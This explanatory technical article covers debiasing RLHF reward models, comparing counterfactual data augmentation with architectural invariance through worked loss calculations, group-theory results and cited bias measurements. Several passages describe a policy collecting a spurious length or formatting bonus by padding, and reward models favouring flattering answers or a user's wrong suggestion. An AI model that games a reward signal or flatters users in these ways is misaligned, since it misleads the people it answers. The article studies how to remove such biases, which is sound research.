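# Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Architectural Invariance for Debiasing Reward Models

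## Reward models, their biases and two ways to remove them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how good people would find the response. Developers use reward models to train language models, including the ones behind chatbots. It is hard to write a rule for what makes an answer good, and much easier to ask people which of two answers they prefer. So developers collect many such comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

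A reward model often learns unintended preferences from the comparisons it is trained on. It may give higher scores to answers that are longer, use headings and bold type, or agree with the user, even when those features don't make the answer better. A language model trained on such scores tends to become wordier or more flattering. One remedy, *counterfactual data augmentation*, adds rewritten comparisons to the training data so that the unwanted feature no longer predicts which answer people preferred. The other, *architectural invariance*, changes how the model computes the score so that the unwanted feature cannot affect it, whatever the training data contain.

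### Training on comparisons

The training data consist of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one a person preferred. The usual design, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, starts from a language model and adds a small linear layer. This layer turns the model's final hidden state (its internal representation of the text it has just read) into a score $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model then links scores to choices. It sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

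$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss to minimise is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding any constant $c(x)$ to every score under a prompt leaves it unchanged. Accuracy on pairs and the ranking of answers under each prompt also stay the same, as *Poolwise* (2026) points out, so the comparisons cannot determine how score levels compare across prompts.

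The prompt-dependent constant $c(x)$ hardly matters when testing for length or formatting bias, because both versions of an answer have the same prompt. In tests for bias towards agreeing with the user, however, the user's opinion is part of the prompt. Changing that opinion and rescoring the same answer therefore gives a difference that includes $c(x')-c(x)$, which training does not determine. A safer test measures how much higher the correct answer scores than the wrong one under each prompt, since the constants then cancel.

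The next stage trains the policy, the language model that is supposed to earn high scores. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the form that Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, give, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

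on average over prompts. The second term charges the policy for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the price. A constant $c(x)$ raises every answer's reward equally and so leaves the best policy where it was, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states as a lemma. Developers can also skip the training and use best-of-N selection: sample N answers and keep the one with the highest score. Either way, features that the score overvalues become more common in the output.

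### How length gets into the score

Suppose people chose the longer answer in 57% of pairs, because longer answers more often contained a step that the shorter ones left out. Suppose also that a weak reward model cannot recognise the missing step but can register length. Let it give $b$ points to the longer answer and none to the shorter. Its average loss is

$$-0.57\log\sigma(b) - 0.43\log\sigma(-b),$$

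which is smallest where $\sigma(b)=0.57$, that is, at $b=\ln(0.57/0.43)\approx 0.28$. Training therefore leaves the model with a bonus of 0.28 points for being longer. The policy can collect that bonus by padding, without ever supplying the missing step.

The 57% figure is realistic. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate in which a language model applied a length-preferring principle to two collections of human comparisons, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and reproduced 57.1% and 57.7% of the human labels. Surface cues also predict the chosen response in the Skywork preference data that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) examines, so training has not malfunctioned when a reward model learns to use them. Problems start when the cues no longer match the quality of the response.

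*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) shows two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short and correct, while the other is long, has bold type, and invents an "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap gives the false answer only a 50.4% chance of being preferred, but a procedure that keeps the top-scoring answer will always choose it over the correct one.

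### How large the biases are

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured biases in five language-model judges, which are general chat models prompted to pick the better of two answers or declare a tie. To test for style bias, Soumik wrote the same content in markdown (headings, lists, bold type) and in plain prose for 50 questions, and showed each pair in both orders. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so an indifferent judge gets 0 and a judge that always picks markdown gets +1. To test for length bias, Soumik paired an answer with a padded version that was, on average, nearly three times as long.

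| Judge | Style bias | Length bias | Markdown chosen, 30-pair subsample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |
| Two human annotators | – | – | 57% |

The last column helps check whether markdown is simply nicer to read. Two annotators, one of them Soumik, chose markdown 57% of the time and agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so people seem close to indifferent. The sample is tiny, but the gap to 97% is too wide for sampling error to explain. Some of the preference may still reflect usefulness, since Claude Sonnet 4 scored +1.00 on mathematics and 0.00 on creative writing. The tests date from April to June 2025, and none of the five judges is a current model.

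Position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first, was at most 0.04 for every judge when Soumik put the identical answer in both slots. This test may understate the bias, because a judge that sees the same text twice can easily call a tie. Soumik also ran the judges on real pairs in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. Ties rose from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o. Some of that increase is sampling noise, but order probably still decided a fair number of close comparisons.

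None of these numbers carries over directly to reward models, because a judge reads both answers together and writes a verdict, whereas a scalar reward model of the kind described above reads one answer at a time and never sees the order of the pair. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested both kinds of system under one protocol. For attributes such as length and formatting, they rewrote each preference pair so that the worse answer gained the attribute and the better one lost it, and counted how many previously correct verdicts flipped. Across seven scalar reward models, changing length flipped between 12.5% and 38.2% of correct verdicts, and changing formatting flipped between 20.4% and 50.2%. Accuracy on the original pairs predicted the flip rate poorly. Two of the scalar models were both right on about 83% of those pairs, yet one flipped on 11.4%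 of its correct verdicts overall and the other on 23.3%.

The direction of length bias also varies between models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five scalar reward models on school mathematics problems with concise correct, verbose correct and incorrect answers. An older model favoured verbose answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against length bias, overcorrected and tended to penalise verbose correct answers relative to shorter wrong ones. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured it on 24% to 63% of the questions that they got right without the suggestion.

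*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that five other reward models averaged 52.5% accuracy, barely above guessing, on the hard part of the RM-Bench test, where the better answer is the less polished one.

### Attributes, transformations and orbits

A *spurious attribute* is a feature of a response or prompt that predicts the preference label in the data but should not affect the score. Someone has to decide which features should not affect it. Fein and colleagues, for instance, ask that length make no difference once correctness is fixed, rather than asking for equal scores at all lengths. Bias in this sense differs from plain error, such as when a model scores "the square root of 36 is 7" above the right answer because it cannot do the calculation. Zhou and colleagues treat such errors separately because changing the style of the answers would not fix them.

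Researchers use *counterfactual rewrites* to test or train against a spurious attribute. In each rewrite, they change one attribute of a text and try to keep everything else the same. Whether they succeed depends heavily on the transformation.

Take first a judge that reads answers A and B, and swap their order. Swapping again restores the original exactly. "Leave alone" and "swap" together form a *group*, a set of transformations that contains the identity (the one that changes nothing), lets any two members be composed into another member, and has an inverse for each. The *orbit* of an input is the set of all versions that the group can produce from it, here just (A, B) and (B, A). Write $s(z)$ for the score of an input $z$, which for the judge could be the probability it gives to A being better, wherever A stands. *Exact invariance* means

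$$s(gz)=s(z)\quad\text{for every transformation } g \text{ in the group and every input } z,$$

including inputs unlike anything in the training data. The difference $s(gz)-s(z)$ is the *invariance gap*. A bias measurement averages such gaps, or counts verdicts that they flip, over some test set, so a small average can hide large gaps on particular inputs.

Shortening an answer with a language model has no inverse. The original can't be recovered, and asking the model to lengthen the result produces some other long answer. Suppose two long solutions to a problem, one sound and one with a blunder in the middle, both shrink to "The answer is 6." A reward model that had to score every answer the same as its shortened version would have to give both solutions equal scores. The orbit for length, meaning the set of answers with the same content at different lengths, is therefore an idealisation,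 and a rewriting model supplies only approximate members of it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that imperfect rewrites can substantially distort even estimates of a reward model's sensitivity, and they rewrote each text twice to offset this.

### The two remedies, and what "invariant" means

In the toy example, counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each pair with the label unchanged. Where people preferred the longer answer, the copy shortens the preferred answer and lengthens the rejected one. In the other 43% of pairs, it does the reverse. The longer answer now wins exactly half the time, so the best length bonus is $\ln(0.5/0.5)=0$. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) describes augmentation as approximately averaging the loss over orbits. But this zero is for the best fit to those particular data. The model can still compute a length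 bonus, and could apply one to a prompt unlike those in training.

Architectural invariance rules out bias from transformations that can be specified exactly, such as swapping the order of two answers. Running the judge on (A, B) and on (B, A) and averaging the two probabilities it gives to A removes the effect of order, because a swap only exchanges the two terms of the average. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) illustrates the general fact that a function averaged over an orbit has the same value at every point in that orbit.

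Another route is *canonicalization*, which maps every member of an orbit to one standard form before scoring. If a program first deletes all markdown symbols, two answers that differ only in those symbols become the same text and must get the same score. Scalar reward models are already invariant to the order of a pair because they score each answer separately, but Fein and colleagues found that all five of their models were sensitive to the order of options listed inside a single text. Using a language model to shorten every answer before scoring would guarantee invariance to length only if it turned all versions of an answer into identical text, which no current rewriter is guaranteed to do.

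Researchers use the word "invariant" for methods that offer much less than this, so it helps to sort them by what they establish.

- **A guarantee.** The computation gives equal scores across the orbit whatever weights training produces. One can check this before training starts, with random weights. Only this is architectural invariance in the strict sense.
- **A penalty.** An extra term in the training loss discourages dependence on the attribute. Ye and colleagues motivate their method with group-invariant kernels (similarity measures that a group of transformations leaves unchanged), but what they train is a Bradley–Terry loss with added regularisers. One of these is the squared correlation, within a batch, between the score and each unwanted feature. The optimiser can accept some correlation in exchange for a better fit to the labels. Even a correlation of zero permits a gap of +1 on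 one answer and −1 on another.
- **A removal.** An edit takes the attribute out of the model's internal representation. Fein and colleagues estimate a direction $p$ (of unit length) that separates verbose from concise answers in the hidden state, and subtract the component along it.

The algebra shows why a removal falls short of a guarantee. Let $w$ be the weights of the final linear layer and $\Delta h$ the change in hidden state when an answer gets longer. Before the edit the invariance gap is $w\cdot\Delta h$, and afterwards it is

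$$w\cdot\big(\Delta h-(p\cdot\Delta h)\,p\big).$$

This is zero only if the rest of $\Delta h$ has no effect on the score, which isn't guaranteed because a network can encode length along several directions. In a best-of-64 test, the edit by Fein and colleagues cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04. The same limit applies when Shinoda and colleagues hold selected neurons at their median values, or when Liu and colleagues adjust $w$ instead of the hidden state.

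## Augmentation as averaging over a group of transformations

Augmentation can produce invariance only through the training loss. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, by Shuxiao Chen, Edgar Dobriban and Jane Lee, shows that when the transformations form a group, training on randomly transformed examples minimises the average of the loss over each example's orbit. Whether this removes a bias depends on how the bias entered the data and, for preference pairs, on which of the two answers the transformations change.

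### The augmented loss

Write $X$ for one training example, including its label, $\theta$ for the model's weights, and $L(\theta,X)$ for the loss on that example. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average of $L$ over the dataset small. For a group $G$ with $|G|$ members, the *augmented loss* of an example is

$$\bar L(\theta,X)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}L(\theta,gX).$$

For an infinite group, such as all rotations of an image, an integral over a uniform distribution takes the place of the sum.

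The transformation acts on the whole example, so the label has to be correct for the new version. If it swaps the order of the two answers in a judge's prompt, the label "first answer better" has to become "second answer better". If it changes only an answer's formatting, the label stays the same, because formatting shouldn't affect which answer is better.

With a small group, a developer can simply add every transformed copy to the dataset. The more common procedure draws transformations at random during training. At each step, the training program picks a small batch $S$ of examples, draws a random $g_i$ for each one, and updates the weights:

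$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla L(\theta_t,g_iX_i).$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Each step uses only one version of each example. Averaged over the random choice of $g$, however, the gradient for an example is

$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\nabla L(\theta,gX)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\nabla L(\theta,gX)=\nabla\bar L(\theta,X),$$

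because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. So each step goes down the slope of the augmented loss on average, with some random error, just as an ordinary training step on a random batch goes down the slope of the ordinary loss. Adding all the copies and drawing them at random pursue the same objective and differ only in the amount of noise.

### The invariance lemma

The framework's central lemma assumes that $gX$ has the same distribution as $X$ for every $g$ in the group, so a transformed example is as likely to appear in the data as the original. This holds for the order of answers in a judge's training data if the dataset's builders shuffled the answers in each pair.

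Take any numerical quantity $f(X)$ with finite variance, such as the loss at some fixed weights, and let $\bar f(x)$ be its average over the orbit of $x$. Under the assumption:

1. $\bar f(x)$ is the expected value of $f(X)$ once we know that $X$ lies in the orbit of $x$.
2. $f(X)$ and $\bar f(X)$ have the same mean.
3. The variance of $f(X)$ splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var} f(X)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\bar f(X)}_{\text{across orbits}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_X\operatorname{Var}_g f(gX)}_{\text{within orbits}}.$$

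The first statement is true because all versions of an example are equally likely, and the other two follow from it by the laws of total expectation and total variance. Averaging over orbits removes the within-orbit variance and does not change the mean.

For example, suppose a judge's loss is 0.9 and 0.7 on the two orders of one pair of answers, and 0.4 and 0.2 on the two orders of another. If all four cases are equally likely, the loss has a mean of 0.55 and a variance of 0.0725. The orbit averages, 0.8 and 0.3, have the same mean but a variance of 0.0625. Averaging removes the 0.01 of variance between the two orders within each pair.

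This averaging is an instance of the Rao–Blackwell theorem, which improves a crude estimate by replacing it with its expected value given a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the unknown quantity. For instance, half the squared difference between the first two observations in a sample is a crude estimate of a population's variance. The order of the observations carries no information about that variance, so we can average the estimate over every pair of observations, which gives the usual sample variance. In augmentation, the orbit is the summary, because if the symmetry is real, which version of an example ended up in the dataset is noise.

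The same split applies to the gradient of the loss. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* shows that augmentation reduces the sampling error of the fitted weights by an amount that depends on how much the gradient varies along orbits. If the gradient doesn't vary along orbits, the reduction is zero. The result assumes a fixed number of weights, a growing dataset and some regularity conditions.

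Huang, Orbanz and Austern (2022) found in *Data Augmentation in the Underparameterized and Overparameterized Regimes* that for simple averages, augmentation reduces variance exactly when the transformations don't increase the variance of the data. For estimates that depend on the data in a more complicated way, such as ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights), variance can rise even when the symmetry is exact. A neural reward model is far more complicated than ridge regression, so the lemma gives a reason to expect steadier training but doesn't guarantee it.

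Language-model rewrites raise a different problem, because they usually have no inverse and so do not form a group. If the transformed examples have the same distribution as the originals, the statements about mean and variance still hold, but the average may differ between versions of the same text. Suppose the only operations are leaving the text alone and stripping its formatting. For a formatted answer, the average is halfway between the scores of the formatted and plain texts. For the plain answer, both operations return the same text, so the average is the plain score. Averaging therefore halves the gap between the two versions' scores but does not remove it.

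### Averaging the loss and averaging the function

Augmentation averages the loss over an orbit. A model can instead average its own output, like the judge in the previous section that reads a pair in both orders. In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, Clare Lyle and colleagues call this feature averaging and compare the two. Let $f$ be the model, $y$ the label and $\ell$ the loss on a single prediction. The two objectives are

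$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g}\ell\big(f(gx),y\big)}_{\text{augmentation}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\ell\Big(\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g}f(gx),\,y\Big)}_{\text{function averaging}}.$$

Function averaging is a form of architectural invariance. Augmentation trains $f$ itself, and the finished model scores each input once, as it arrives.

If $\ell$ is convex in the prediction, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points, then by Jensen's inequality the loss at an average prediction is no greater than the average of the losses. Function averaging therefore never gives a higher loss than the augmented loss of the same $f$. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the margin, which is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's. If a pair has a margin of 2 in one version and 0 in another, the losses are 0.127 and 0.693, and their average is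 0.410. The loss at the average margin of 1 is 0.313.

The argument requires the loss to be convex in the prediction, as Lyle (2022) makes explicit in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, but that doesn't affect the argument.

Giving two versions of one pair different margins raises the augmented loss by 0.097, from 0.313 to 0.410. Augmentation therefore pushes a model somewhat towards invariance, although it only minimises an average loss and never requires an invariant function. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* proves that the best weights under the augmented loss are exactly invariant if the model is linear, the loss is strictly convex, and the group acts on the inputs by linear maps. Averaging a linear function over the group gives another linear function, which training could also have chosen.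 If the best model were not invariant, its average would have a strictly lower loss, which is a contradiction. This argument does not extend to neural networks, because there may be no single setting of the weights that reproduces the average of the network's outputs.

Jensen's inequality also does not determine how to train. It compares a function with its own average, but training through the average produces a different function. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to classify images of clothing at any angle, averaging each prediction over a random sample of rotations. During training, the loss of the networks' unaveraged outputs rose, and only the averages were accurate. In a second experiment with just four rotations, exact averaging lowered the training loss, but the network overfitted. Lyle and colleagues recommend training with either method and averaging the outputs when the model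 is in use.

The inequality doesn't guarantee that averaging preserves accuracy, because accuracy isn't convex. Suppose a model ranks a pair correctly in three of its four versions, each time by a margin of 0.1, and gets the fourth wrong by 1. Its accuracy is 75%, but its average margin is −0.175, so the averaged model is wrong on all four. The paper gives a counterexample of this kind. A developer who averages scores should check accuracy as well as loss.

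### When the data are not symmetric

The invariance lemma requires the data to be symmetric already, and biased preference data are not. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, counted features in 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork preference collection. When exactly one answer had list-style structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when exactly one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. If exchanging the styles of the two answers left the distribution unchanged, both figures would be 50%.

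On such data, the augmented loss and the ordinary loss have different expected values, so augmentation does more than reduce noise. In the length example from the previous section, where the longer answer won 57% of pairs, the weak model with its 0.28-point length bonus has an average loss of 0.683 on the original pairs, against 0.693 for a model that ignores length. Adding the length-reversed copies to the training set raises the first model's loss to 0.703 and leaves the second's at 0.693, so the model that ignores length now has the lower loss. Collecting more pairs of the original kind would not have reversed the ranking, because it would only have made the estimate of the 57% more precise.

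However, according to Lyle, when labels vary within an orbit, a model that gives every member the same output can't get its loss below a floor set by that variation. In the length example, the weak model's accuracy on ordinary pairs drops from 57% to 50% once it ignores length. A stronger model could make up for the lost accuracy by recognising the missing step that was the real reason for many of the preferences. If it can't, debiasing makes it less accurate on data that resemble its training set.

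*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald et al., 2023) identifies the distribution that an augmented model fits, using medical notes as an example. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style predicts the diagnosis. A classifier trained at one hospital may rely on that style and then fail at another. Suppose we had every note as each of the $K$ caregivers would have written it. Training on all $K$ versions with the diagnosis unchanged has the same expected loss as training on a distribution where style is uniformly random and independent of diagnosis. The best classifier for that distribution uses only the medical content. Its accuracy is the same however style and diagnosis are linked, and no other classifier has better worst-case performance across all such links.

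The result depends on the rewrites being perfect and on the medical content being fully recoverable from each note. It also depends on a judgement about which correlations are spurious, and that judgement can't be derived mathematically.

The transformations must also change only the features that should not affect the prediction. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) uses the example of a classifier that learns to recognise camels by the desert behind them. One could intervene directly by photographing camels in pastures and cows in deserts. Randomly altering the colours in existing photographs can imitate this intervention, provided that it changes the features of the landscape and not those of the animal. For reward models, a rewrite must likewise change the style and leave alone whatever made the answer better or worse.

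Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, separate this effect from variance reduction by assuming unlimited data, which removes sampling noise. They study *confounding*, in which a hidden cause affects both the input and the outcome. In preference data, the hidden cause might be a careful writer who uses headings and also gets the facts right, so that headings predict the preference without causing it. For a linear model with normally distributed variables, they prove that transformations which leave the true outcome unchanged never make confounding bias worse, and that they reduce it only if they move the input along the spurious features. Converting British spelling to American would therefore be harmless but would not reduce a bonus for headings. In their simulations, augmentation brought the estimates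 closer to the true effect. They kept the augmented dataset the same size as the original, so extra data could not explain the gains.

### One style attribute, four pairs

The choice of which answers to rewrite matters as much as the choice of attribute, and a small example shows why. Suppose that a reward model computes

$$r=q+b\,s,$$

where $q$ is the quality of the answer, $s$ is 1 if the answer uses markdown and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is the bonus for markdown. Suppose also that the preferred answer is better by one point of quality. A developer can switch the markdown of each answer on or off, which gives a group of four transformations: change neither answer, the preferred one, the rejected one, or both. The orbit of the pair contains every combination of styles.

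| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Loss at $b=0$ | Loss at $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | plain | $1$ | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| markdown | plain | $1+b$ | 0.313 | 0.127 |
| plain | markdown | $1-b$ | 0.313 | 0.693 |
| markdown | markdown | $1$ | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| **Total** (before rounding) | | | **1.253** | **1.447** |

With $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ for the loss at margin $m$, the total is

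$$2\,\ell(1)+\ell(1+b)+\ell(1-b).$$

Replacing $b$ by $-b$ leaves the total unchanged, and the total is strictly convex in $b$, so its minimum is at $b=0$. This holds for any quality margin, so a dataset with mixed margins also has its minimum at $b=0$, provided that every pair appears in all four combinations.

Only pairs in which exactly one answer has markdown affect $b$. If a developer rewrites both answers in the same style, whether markdown or plain prose, the bonus cancels and the margin is 1, so the loss is the same for every value of $b$. If the original pairs stay in the training set, they alone determine $b$, no matter how many matched copies are added. Switching the style of each answer has a different effect when the original styles differ. If only the preferred answer has markdown, the switch produces a pair in which only the rejected answer has it, and that pair counteracts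 the bonus.

Suppose the preferred answer has the markdown in 65.5% of the mixed pairs, the figure Bharadwaj and colleagues measured for structure, and the rejected answer has it in the rest. If the quality margin is always 1, the loss is smallest at $b\approx0.44$. Adding the reversed copy of each mixed pair moves the minimum to $b=0$.

Adding markdown only to the rejected answers trains the model to penalize markdown instead of ignoring it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the preferred answer as it is and writes the suspect feature into the rejected one. Bharadwaj and colleagues do the same when neither answer has the feature to begin with. In the example, each such pair has a margin of $1-b$. Its loss is 0.313 at $b=0$ and 0.127 at $b=-1$, and it keeps falling as $b$ becomes more negative, so these pairs have no optimum at zero or any other value. They keep increasing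 the penalty on markdown until other training pairs, or the end of training, stop the process.

A limited number of these pairs can still help offset data biased the other way. For every 100 mixed pairs with the 65.5% imbalance, adding 31 pairs in which only the rejected answer has markdown brings the best $b$ to zero. Adding 100 takes it to about −0.49, a penalty slightly larger than the original bonus. The right number depends on the imbalance, which differs between attributes and datasets, whereas two-sided rewriting brings $b$ to zero without the imbalance having to be measured. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalise verbose correct answers, so real models do overshoot, although this doesn't show that one-sided rewriting was the cause.

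A negative $b$ is not always a mistake. If people dislike vague or flattering answers, a reward model should score them lower, so Bharadwaj and colleagues compare their models with human judgements instead of requiring equal scores. Their reward models usually scored the more structured of two versions higher, and disagreed with the majority of three annotators on only about 15% of those pairs, so the annotators must usually have favoured structure too. Training a model to penalise lists would move it away from what those annotators preferred.

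**Tie labels.** A developer can also pair an answer with its own rewrite and label the two a tie. The Bradley–Terry model has no separate outcome for ties, so the usual approach is to train towards a preference probability of one half. If $d$ is the invariance gap between the two versions, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\ell(d)+\tfrac12\,\ell(-d)\;\approx\;\ln 2+\frac{d^2}{8}\quad\text{for small } d.$$

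The tie-label loss is smallest at $d=0$, where it is 0.693, and grows as the gap widens in either direction, reaching 0.813 at $d=\pm1$. Both versions have the same content, so quality does not affect the gap. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead applies tie labels to two answers paired with a prompt that neither addresses. This teaches the model not to reward bullet points in an irrelevant answer, but it does not directly limit the bonus for them in a relevant one.

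Tie labels also penalize a kind of style sensitivity that the four pairs can reward. The example assumed one bonus $b$ for all answers, but a neural network can treat each answer differently. Suppose it adds a point for markdown on the good answer and subtracts a point for markdown on the bad one. The four margins become 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the total loss falls from 1.253 to 0.616. Augmentation thus rewards sensitivity to style when it widens the gap between good and bad answers. Averaging each answer's score over its two versions would do better still, with a margin of 2 in every row and a total loss of 0.508, but the augmented loss doesn't force the network to find that solution. Tie labels penalize the +1 gap between the good answer's two versions and the −1 gap between the bad answer's two versions separately, so the gaps cannot cancel out.

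## Whether augmented training produces exact invariance

Augmented training does not necessarily make a neural network exactly invariant, even when the transformations form a group and the training set contains every transformed copy. A network whose initial weights are symmetric can stay symmetric, but one whose initial weights are not may become more or less invariant during training. The average of many independently trained networks can be invariant even when no individual network is, but this is little help to a developer who trains only one reward model.

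### A model with one weight

The four markdown and plain-text pairs from the previous section are enough to show the problem. This time, let the quality $q$ be ½ for the good answer and −½ for the bad one, and let $s$ be 1 for markdown and −1 for plain text. Suppose the reward model computes

$$r=q\,e^{us}$$

and training can change only the weight $u$. At $u=0$, style has no effect. A positive $u$ makes markdown amplify the score, so good answers gain from it and bad answers lose. The total loss over the four pairs is

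$$\ell(e^{-u})+2\,\ell(\cosh u)+\ell(e^{u}),\qquad \cosh u=\tfrac12(e^{u}+e^{-u}).$$

This is 1.253 at $u=0$, 0.977 at $u=1$ and about 0.657 at its lowest point, near $u=2.4$. At that point, the model scores the good answer 5.51 with markdown and 0.05 without it.

Replacing $u$ by $-u$ only exchanges the roles of markdown and plain text, so the loss is symmetric about zero and its slope there is 0. A model that starts at exactly $u=0$ therefore stays there. But $u=0$ is a local maximum of the loss, so after any small perturbation, training moves $u$ to 2.4 or −2.4. Training thus makes the model extremely sensitive to style, even though the augmentation is complete and the rewrites are perfect.

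The hill exists because the model scores the good answer only 1 point above the bad one at $u=0$. If this quality margin were above about 2.2 points, the hill would be a valley, and training would remove any small dependence on style. So whether augmentation produces invariance can depend on how well the model already fits the data.

### When a symmetric network stays symmetric

Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth (2023), in *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks*, found the same pattern in deep networks. They study *equivariance*, in which the output transforms along with the input. If an equivariant network outlines an apple in a photograph, rotating the photograph rotates the outline. Invariance is the special case in which the output doesn't change. They compare training an ordinary network on augmented data with training one that restricts every layer to weights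 that make the layer equivariant, so that the whole network is exactly equivariant. The weights this restriction allows form the *symmetric set*, which in the one-weight model is the single point $u=0$.

Their analysis uses the fact that transforming the input has the same effect on the loss as transforming the weights, provided that the network's nonlinear steps respect the transformation. In the example, changing the sign of $s$ does the same as changing the sign of $u$. If $R(A)$ is the ordinary average loss at weights $A$, and $gA$ denotes the transformed weights, the augmented loss is

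$$R^{\text{aug}}(A)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}R(gA).$$

For weights in the symmetric set, $gA=A$ for every $g$, and the gradient becomes

$$\nabla R^{\text{aug}}(A)=\Pi_G\,\nabla R(A).$$

Here $\Pi_G$ averages a direction over the group, which keeps its symmetric part and cancels the rest. The averaged gradient therefore has no component that would move the weights out of the symmetric set.

The architecture can still interfere, because many architectures force some weights to be zero. A convolutional network, for instance, slides a small filter over an image, and the filter is zero outside a fixed window. Training has to remove the forbidden part of each update, an operation written $\Pi_{\mathcal L}$. The *compatibility condition* requires that

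$$\Pi_{\mathcal L}\Pi_G=\Pi_G\Pi_{\mathcal L},$$

so that averaging over the group and removing the forbidden part give the same result in either order. A cross-shaped filter satisfies this for quarter turns, since a rotated cross is the same cross. A filter that includes only some of its window's corners fails, because averaging its four rotations puts non-zero weights in corners that must stay empty.

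Under this condition, the augmented and the restricted network have the same *stationary points* (weights at which the gradient is zero and training stops) within the symmetric set. A network that starts in the symmetric set also stays there if training adjusts the weights along perpendicular directions on a common scale. Both results assume that the loss covers every transformation equally. They hold for gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, and for gradient descent on the full dataset, but not necessarily for training on random batches.

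Random batches can move a network away from exact symmetry, as an experiment on handwritten digits shows. Nordenfors and colleagues first trained networks with a built-in symmetry under quarter turns, then removed the restriction and continued training on augmented data. With cross-shaped filters and full-dataset gradient descent, the weights were only about $10^{-7}$ from the symmetric set after 50 passes through the data. With batches of 25 or 100 images, the distance settled at around $10^{-3}$, and with one image at a time the networks drifted much further. Networks with lopsided filters moved away even under full-dataset gradient descent, as the theory predicts.

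### Why the symmetric set may not attract

Most networks start outside the symmetric set. To see what happens to one that starts nearby, write its weights as $A=X+Y$, where $X$ is in the symmetric set and $Y$ is a small departure perpendicular to it. To first order, $X$ moves exactly as it would in the restricted network, while the departure follows

$$\dot Y=-\Pi_{\mathcal L}\,(R^{\text{aug}})''(X)\,Y.$$

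The matrix $(R^{\text{aug}})''$ measures the curvature of the augmented loss. Where the loss curves upwards in every asymmetric direction, the departure shrinks. If it curves downwards in even one, a departure in that direction grows exponentially, as it does near $u=0$ in the example.

The restricted network cannot move in asymmetric directions, so curvature in those directions doesn't affect it. Nordenfors and colleagues prove that a strictly stable point of augmented training in the symmetric set is also stable for the restricted network, and construct a case where the converse fails. Their theorems don't cover stationary points outside the symmetric set, where an augmented network may well end up.

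Instability can be useful if the restricted network is stuck at a poor solution, because the augmented network can leave that solution and find a better one. However, the better solution may not be symmetric.

Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, make the symmetric set attract by adding a penalty to the augmented loss:

$$R^{\text{aug}}(A)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert Y\rVert^2.$$

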